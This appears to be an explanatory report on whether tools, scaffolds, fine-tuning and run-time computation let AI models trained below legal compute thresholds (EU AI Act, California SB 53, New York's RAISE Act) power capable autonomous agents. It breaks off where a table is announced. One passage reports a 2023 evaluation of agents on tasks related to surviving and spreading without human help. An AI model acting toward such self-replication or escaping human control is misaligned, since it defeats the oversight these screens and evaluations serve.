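# Can Scaffolds, Fine-Tuning and Inference Compute Make Autonomous Agents of Models Below Training-Compute Thresholds?

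## What is a training-compute screen, and how could a capable agent pass below it?

A training-compute screen is a rule that selects AI models for closer scrutiny based on how much computation was used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such rules differ in which operations they count.

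Both thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But developers can also make an agent more capable after the main training run by giving the model tools, letting it reason at length and training it further on the tasks they want done. Most of this uses little compute compared with the original run, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be the basis of a very capable agent.

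### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total number of operations, not the number per second, and the law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends these rules, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip that runs at 312 trillion operations per second for a week and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

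For a language model, two published numbers are usually enough for an estimate. Text enters training as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model itself consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication, one addition) and about four more when the training procedure works backwards to adjust the parameters. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

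training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters for designs known as mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. One example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training run. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European line and a thirtieth of 10^26. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, well over the European line, but would mostly count operations that never took place.

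The company's reported chip time for that run, 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800s, is also consistent with the compute figure. Dividing the figure by that time gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which is believable for hardware a generation newer than the A100.

### Why a count of operations could stand in for ability

The case for counting operations begins with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs. They show that a model's loss (how far off its predictions are, ideally on text it has not seen) falls smoothly as developers increase compute along with parameters and data. Ability at real tasks also rises, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose performance at arithmetic was close to zero in the smaller models and well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler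 call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but these correlations are all loose.

The advantages of a training-compute screen are mostly practical. Developers plan expensive runs in detail, so they know the approximate total before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for better security around the weights. Afterwards, a cloud provider can verify the usage without seeing the model's design or data. Training compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score, because with a given method a developer cannot reduce it without making the model less capable. The screen leaves out most universities and small firms, which cannot afford such large runs. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

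How crude a compute threshold can acceptably be depends on its use. It can serve as a screen, which selects models for further scrutiny, or as a determinant, which settles what their developers must do. Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds should be used as screens and, with a few precautionary exceptions, not as determinants. They would have a crude measure trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and leave decisions about safeguards until the test results are in. Other regulators already use screens. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins a thorough assessment of ecological risk only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

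Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after California's governor had questioned such thresholds, defends them on economic grounds. It argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups, and that most of the tests would go to models nobody had reason to worry about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that when the duties are as light as registration, the harm in selecting the wrong model is some unnecessary paperwork.

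### Hooker's objection and the reply

The best-known attack on compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), by Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the model developer Cohere. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because smaller models keep overtaking larger ones as data and methods improve. Her argument also applies to agents, because training FLOP leaves out whatever happens later. A developer can sample many answers and keep the best, have the model reason step by step, connect it to a searchable library, or train it on the output of a stronger model, all while barely raising the count. She also objected that FLOP is counted for a single model, although risk depends on the system around it. Models with tools outperform the same models without them, and none of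 the rules explained how to treat an agent or a chain of several models.

Cohere turned the essay into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which warned that models well below a compute threshold may come to outperform models above it and yet face less oversight. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates the argument, treating inference compute, distillation and fine-tuning as separate ways for a capable model to stay below the threshold.

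Defenders reply that a screen only has to select models for testing, not measure how dangerous they are. This reply works well for large, harmless models, because their developers can drop the precautions once the tests find nothing. It is much weaker for small, dangerous models, because those that pass below the screen never reach the second-stage tests.

To account for enhancements made after training, Heim and Koessler suggest choosing the threshold with enhanced systems in mind (ChatGPT, for example, rather than the underlying model) and perhaps adding a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for enhancements not yet invented. They also expected improvements after training to remain incremental, and thought them unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" whole generations of larger ones, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models.

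That forecast dates from the summer of 2024, just before OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Transformer discussed o1 directly and conceded that thresholds might increasingly miss dangerous models. It proposed counting reinforcement learning or run-time computation as well, or adding a clause to cover any model of similar ability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that enough run-time computation might lift a model from below the threshold to the level of those above it, a possibility that threatens the whole approach. But it also says that returns flatten, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might find no good use for most of it without much more research.

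### From a trained model to a working agent

DeepSeek's models show when each addition is made. Like other language models, DeepSeek-V3 was first pre-trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Scaling laws describe this phase, which took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions.

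Post-training is the training that follows the original run. A post-training enhancement is any technique, with or without more training, that makes the model more capable using little compute relative to that run. Fine-tuning trains the existing weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek's method generates a group of answers to each question and credits each answer with its score minus the group's average, so even a mediocre answer earns credit if the others were worse.

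Distillation trains a student model on the outputs, or output probabilities, of a stronger teacher. DeepSeek used it to give V3 some of the reasoning patterns of R1, its model built for long chains of thought. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, under 0.2 per cent of its total training time. A count that covers only the student's training leaves out the compute used for the teacher.

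Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training compute alone, partly because fine-tuning usually used only about 1 per cent as much. The share was larger for the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), where DeepSeek puts the post-training budget at more than 10 per cent of the pre-training budget. The company continued pre-training a V3.1 checkpoint on about 944 billion tokens, then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. It distilled their outputs into one general model and ran reinforcement learning on that model.

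At this stage, the model still only emits text. A scaffold, or harness, turns it into an agent. The scaffold is ordinary software that passes the task to the model, reads the reply, carries out any command in it (a web search, a line of code), adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the work is finished or the budget runs out. DeepSeek had prepared V3.2 for such loops with tens of thousands of practice tasks in coding and search, many with real tools. The scaffold changes no weights and adds no training FLOP, but its design affects how well the agent performs. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, a better way of handling records too long for the model's memory raised V3.2's score from 51.4 to 67.6 per cent.

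Each call to the model also uses inference compute, the computation needed to run it. This is roughly two operations per active parameter per token. For a model of V3's size, a million tokens of reasoning and tool use take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, excluding the extra computation for long records, or about one forty-millionth of the training compute. The total across all of a popular model's users can exceed the training compute, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, but one user can make a great many attempts at a hard problem without coming close to it.

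### Measuring autonomy

Autonomous capability is the ability to complete long tasks of many steps without human help. The common yardstick for it comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a shell script in a list of files (three seconds) to speeding up a program for testing trading strategies (eight hours). They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times on every one, and fitted a curve:

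probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. The agent therefore succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses this definition.

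An agent with a two-hour horizon may still be unreliable on two-hour jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. Their "skilled person" was also new to the project. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Nearly all the tasks are software tasks, and they are tidier than most real work.

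Expressing a scaffold's effect as a multiple of the time horizon can mislead, because equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Time horizons are still useful here because they measure an agent, meaning a model together with its scaffold, whereas a compute threshold applies only to the model.

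### What would count as a miss

A screen has missed if somebody builds an agent with the capability it was meant to catch, using a model whose counted training compute is below the line. Anyone claiming a miss has to specify which line. On the estimate above, DeepSeek-V3 is below both, while a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be below only the 10^26 line.

Whether a capable agent can pass below the screen also depends on whether capability is measured in absolute terms or relative to other models, and the rules differ on this. The AI Act focuses on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that standard, an improvement available to everyone, such as a scaffold, changes little, because the owners of larger models will use it too. The "leapfrog" forecast also concerns relative capability, so it could hold even if every model below the threshold became far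 more capable.

Executive Order 14110 described dangers in absolute terms: help for non-experts in making weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. An agent that can break into a hospital's network remains dangerous after a better one exists, though defenders may have had time to prepare. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes a weaker screen each year, as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes one estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP of training would take 10^25 after thirty months, even without added tools. Transformer's article defends thresholds only as a way to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear, and deliberately leaves aside what happens as those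 abilities spread to smaller models.

This erosion makes it hard to attribute a miss to scaffolds, fine-tuning or run-time computation. DeepSeek reported that V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. Efficient pre-training and distillation from R1 both contributed to that result, and we cannot tell from the headline scores how much each contributed. Attributing the gain to an addition requires comparing the same model with and without it.

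## What do the laws in force count as training compute?

In general, the laws count the computation a model's own developer uses for training, including fine-tuning, and leave out the computation people use to run the finished model. A scaffold doesn't add to the total under any of these laws. The European Union's rules are the broadest, because providers must also count most of the computation they used to generate training data. California and New York require developers to add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, but their threshold is ten times the European one.

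The table below compares the rules in the European Union, California and New York. The European column combines the AI Act with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the Act's thresholds. The other columns cover the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026. The European and Californian rules already apply, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

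| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts, as does reinforcement learning | Same as California |
| Fine-tuning by another firm | That firm becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | No separate rule | No separate rule |
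| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, after the repeal of a distillation clause |
| Running the finished model | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scaffolds | Do not count, but tools can matter for designation | Not in the count | Not in the count |
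| Way to cover a model below the line | Designation by the Commission | None | None |

The guidelines are not binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025 and have a 2025 reference number. A legal update on Mondaq, a site that carries law-firm notes, dates them to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake.

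### The European presumption and the power to designate

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to its systemic-risk class, which covers the most advanced models and is presumed to include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the main pre-training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. If the first estimate is below the threshold, they must track the total for as long as the model is in development or use.

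A provider can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence and keep meeting its duties while the European Commission decides. The Commission advises providers to send details of expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can handle at once) along with benchmark results. Tools can therefore affect the assessment of a model above the threshold, even though they don't affect its compute total. Providers can't use safeguards to argue for exemption, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk.

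The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, so the law can still apply to an agent built on such a model. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

Designation is slower than the presumption, though. A provider has duties as soon as its model passes 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, these duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of a decision, and somebody has to notice the model first. The Commission must also find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It expects that level to rise over time, so a dangerous agent that is well behind the best models of its day might not qualify.

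Providers of models below 10^25 FLOP still have duties, though lighter ones, if the models count as general-purpose. The Commission's indicator is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. It based the figure on models with roughly one billion parameters, and its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does.

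DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls between the two European thresholds. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source releases can be exempt from the documentation requirement. The provider does not have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

### What goes into the European total

Under the general rule for the 10^25 threshold, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). The Commission left the list open because techniques change quickly.

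Providers count the forward passes (runs of a model) that generate synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning should cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, though the guidelines do not mention them by name. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

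Several other costs stay out of the total:

- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research whose only benefit is what the staff learned from it
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the training of the teacher in distillation

The last exemption matters most for small models. Suppose a teacher model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a student model. At two operations per active parameter per token, this takes about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the European threshold, and the student's provider has to count it. Training the teacher took about 45 times as much compute, none of which counts towards the student's total.

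When a provider merges existing models or starts training from existing weights, rather than learning from a model's outputs, it has to include the compute that produced those weights.

Providers can estimate the total from the model's architecture, using the six-operations rule, or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, which is far larger than the share of computation that DeepSeek used for V3's post-training.

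### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run onwards. Whatever the provider does to it later, before or after release, adds to its training compute total, even if the provider hires another company to do the work.

A downstream modifier, an outside firm that changes the model for its own purposes, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative measure because training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a single absolute figure would treat small and large models differently.

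A modifier may not know the original figure and may have no way to estimate it. In that case the guidelines substitute a third of one of the legal thresholds:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications today reach a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so an outside firm could repeat post-training on the scale of V3.2 several times without reaching it. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission presents this as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

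A scaffold can never reach the training-compute threshold, but a firm that builds one around a model and sells the result may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which do not depend on compute.

The one-third test also counts fewer kinds of compute than the 10^25 test. When the original model is below 10^25, the definition of training compute covers only operations that directly update the weights. On that reading, a modifier can use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data without getting closer to the one-third threshold.

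### The same addition by two different companies

Suppose a company trains a language model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. Someone later trains it further on long programming tasks, using another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The further training uses 28 per cent as much compute as the original training, and the total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the original company did the extra training, its model has crossed the compute threshold. The company must notify the Commission, and it must meet the systemic-risk duties unless it can show that the model is not among the most advanced. It also loses any open-source exemption. If the company had planned the extra training from the start, it should have included that compute in the estimate it made before pre-training.

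If an unrelated firm did the training, it would not become a provider or owe a provider's duties, because 28 per cent is less than a third. The original company's model would still be at 9 × 10^24, so that company would owe only the lighter duties. Nobody would have to assess the systemic risk of the modified weights, even if they were identical to those in the first case.

The Commission could still act, since the one-third figure is only an indicator. It could argue that the firm had significantly changed the model and was therefore its provider, and then designate the modified version. But it would have to find the model first, and the firm has no duty to report it.

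If the firm uses more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes a provider and has to count the compute that went into the existing weights. The total would be over 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption should apply. The guidelines state this result explicitly only where the original model was already in the systemic-risk class. For a smaller original model, the result follows from the counting rules, and a firm could dispute it.

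The outcome also changes if the firm cannot estimate the original model's training compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, because its threshold then falls to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP it used is 75 times that, so it becomes a provider, though its duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out the original figure, and original providers who want customers have a reason to publish it.

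The example is also well within the permitted error. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true figure is up to 1.17 × 10^25, so a provider could honestly report a number below the threshold for a model that is above it. The guidelines don't explain how to treat a chain of firms that each add less than a third.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, a 2023 federal order that has since been revoked. California's legislature then used it in SB 1047, which also set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, which relied more on transparency and less on direct control of developers'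 operations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It sets no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

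The model in the European example would reach about 12 per cent of California's threshold, so neither company would have any duties under the state's law. If every figure were ten times larger, the original developer's extra training would bring the total to 1.15 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model.

The answer is less clear for an outside firm. Its modified model may well be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this firm used only 2.5 × 10^25. The more natural reading is that the firm is not a frontier developer. A regulator could reply that the definition refers to a total that includes the original run, and the California Legislature did not settle the point in the text.

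SB 53 addresses scaffolds only indirectly. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for combination with other software, and a harm caused by such a combination can count as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it. Both provisions apply only to models already above 10^26.

California also has no equivalent of the Commission's designation power. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but any change needs new legislation. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders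 can verify it, both of which favour a training-compute threshold. Lawmakers acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and the threshold might miss these models.

New York's legislature originally went further on distillation. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The clause would therefore have covered distilled models trained with less than a tenth of the compute in the main threshold.

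New York has since removed that clause. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also concludes that the two laws now cover the same models. A student model in New York will count as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of which teacher model was used.

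Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main novelty is a mandatory independent audit, which is a duty for developers the law already covers.

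### Are the laws silent on inference?

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that no existing compute threshold addresses inference. His table covers the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and a non-statutory UK code of practice, but leaves out the American state laws. The California and New York laws strengthen his case, since neither law's definition mentions the computation used to run a model.

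But the European entry needs a correction, because generating synthetic data is itself inference. Suppose a developer has its model attempt a programming task 100 times and then trains on the ten best attempts. The guidelines require the developer to count the compute for all 100 attempts, unless the data is public. If a customer has the finished model attempt the same task 100 times and keeps the best answer, none of that compute counts, even though the computation may be the same, because the output isn't used for training.

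Ansari also claims that none of the regimes attaches an obligation to inference, which is true only for models below the thresholds. Above them, European providers must keep assessing systemic risks for as long as a model is in use. In California, large frontier developers must manage the risks of using their own frontier models internally and send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months. Below the thresholds, only the Commission's designation power lets a regulator respond to what a model can do with run-time computation.

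## How much do tools and scaffolds add to an unchanged model?

Tools and scaffolds can greatly improve a model's performance, but the gain varies widely by task. It is largest where the model lacks something specific, such as exact arithmetic, current information or a record of its earlier work. Once a model has a simple working loop and the right tools, a more elaborate scaffold often makes little difference to how many tasks the model completes.

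### How an agent scaffold works

Suppose an accounting program gives wrong totals and its owner wants a model to fix it. Without tools or a scaffold, the model can only read the code the owner pastes in and reply. An agent scaffold lets the same model work on the problem over several rounds.

Inside a scaffold, the model only has to choose one action in each round, such as a command to run the program on a small example. A bare model has to write its whole answer in one go, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

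The scaffold carries out actions for the model, which makes up for things that language models do badly or cannot do at all. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic, a search engine finds facts newer than the training data, and a command line lets the model change files.

Next, the scaffold returns the result to the model, perhaps as an error message or a list of failed tests. This lets an agent find out that its code crashes and try something else, which a bare model cannot do. Some scaffolds also prompt the model to reflect at this point. In Reflexion, an agent design from 2023, the model writes down how it could have done better, and the scaffold includes that note in the next attempt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improved GPT-4's results on programming and reasoning tests.

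The scaffold also has to manage memory, because a model starts each call with only the text it receives. Long jobs eventually outgrow the model's context length. The scaffold can then drop the oldest entries or replace them with a summary (called compaction). It can also save material outside the conversation. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that Davidson and colleagues describe, stores working code for each skill it learns and builds harder skills from those.

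Finally, the scaffold can check candidate answers before accepting one. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of fixing the accounting program on each attempt, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 65 per cent of the time, and the scaffold can find it by running the program's own tests. If there are no tests, the scaffold can take a majority vote or have another model rate the answers. These checks help only if they can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

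Some scaffolds have only some of these parts. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes four scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop of action and result. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give strategic advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. It then runs only the highest-rated one. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, is a simple loop with a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar loop but can also start helper agents to search the code or plan. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's own scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists.

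### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator might raise a maths score by ten points, and a search engine might raise a history score by five. These numbers are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted such gains into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. It takes four steps to calculate:

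1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C and without the enhancement. The training should be compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would have reached p.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C but with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

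As a toy example, suppose a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP answers 50 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and 62 per cent with a search engine. Models of the same family without search reach 62 per cent at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain from search is 5. The model is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but with search it performs on these questions like a model trained with twice that much compute.

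The third step is the difficult one because it requires larger models that someone has already trained and tested, so Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20-fold.

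In other cases they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, one method of checking mathematical solutions step by step raised scores by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher without the method. The gain from checking was therefore equivalent to using about 200^(8/20), or roughly 8, times the compute.

### The 2023 survey and its limits

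Most of the enhancements in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 on some benchmark, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. The compute needed to run the model ranged from unchanged to about 100 times higher, and occasionally more. The table gives five examples from Davidson and colleagues.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
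|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: several tools, including a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates; no clear gain on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar passages from a database | 43 on one text-prediction dataset; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
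| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |

Only the last of these leaves the model's weights strictly unchanged. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) tries up to five continuations at each of up to eight steps, and calls the model twice for each continuation. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt containing a few examples on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Davidson and colleagues used common estimates of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. If those estimates are right, a scaffold let a model below the European threshold outscore one above it, although only on one benchmark and only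 when the larger model had no scaffold.

These figures are best read as a record of what was possible in 2023. Davidson and colleagues relied on scores from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors may have chosen benchmarks that suited it, and ran no experiments of their own. Many of the results are lower bounds, and some fitted lines rest on very few points. One line gave a gain of 1.2 million for two techniques combined on a maths benchmark, and the team thought some estimates of this kind were implausibly high. A figure can also be large because extra training hardly helps on the benchmark, rather than because the enhancement helps a lot.

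Most of the gains were also narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more training usually improves many abilities at once. Multiplying the figures together could overstate the combined gain, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. The survey did not establish how much a full set of enhancements would improve a model, or how the gains change as models get larger.

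The measure often cannot be applied to autonomous agents. One agent in the survey combined several copies of GPT-4 with laboratory hardware and synthesised chemicals. A bare model cannot do this, however much training it has had, so there is no value of C′ to estimate. But a scaffold that makes a new kind of task possible does not necessarily make the agent good at long tasks. Davidson and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Kinniment and colleagues tested four agent designs on tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents could generally complete the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

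### What tools add to reasoning models

Tools still help models that reason at length before answering. In an article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, the research organisation Epoch AI compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with and without tools. With tools, o3 performed significantly better at the same training compute, although Epoch calls its estimates of that compute speculative. The two groups warn that the gap between a bare model and the same model in a well-designed system may widen as system design improves.

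The size of the improvement depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that o3 scored 98.4 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it could use a Python interpreter. OpenAI warned against comparing such scores with those of models without tools, since a computer makes the exam easier. That is sensible when ranking models, but the right baseline for measuring what a tool adds is the same model's score without it.

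Scores with and without tools are available for o4-mini, a smaller model from the same release. On AIME, it scored 92.7 per cent without tools, according to AI News, and 99.5 per cent with Python, according to OpenAI, so Python eliminated more than nine-tenths of the errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, Python and web browsing together raised its score only from 14.28 to 17.70 per cent. A short program can solve many competition mathematics problems, but an obscure question in ecology or classics may require knowledge that the model can neither calculate nor easily find.

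OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reports that the company's research agent scored 26.6 per cent on that exam with browsing and Python, about twice the 13.0 per cent that o3-mini scored at its high setting. But OpenAI had trained the agent's model for browsing, so the gain comes from both tools and training.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 gap

The most dramatic recent example concerns memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. Scores depend partly on how few actions the agent takes compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

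The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for each level of reasoning effort. The table below rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

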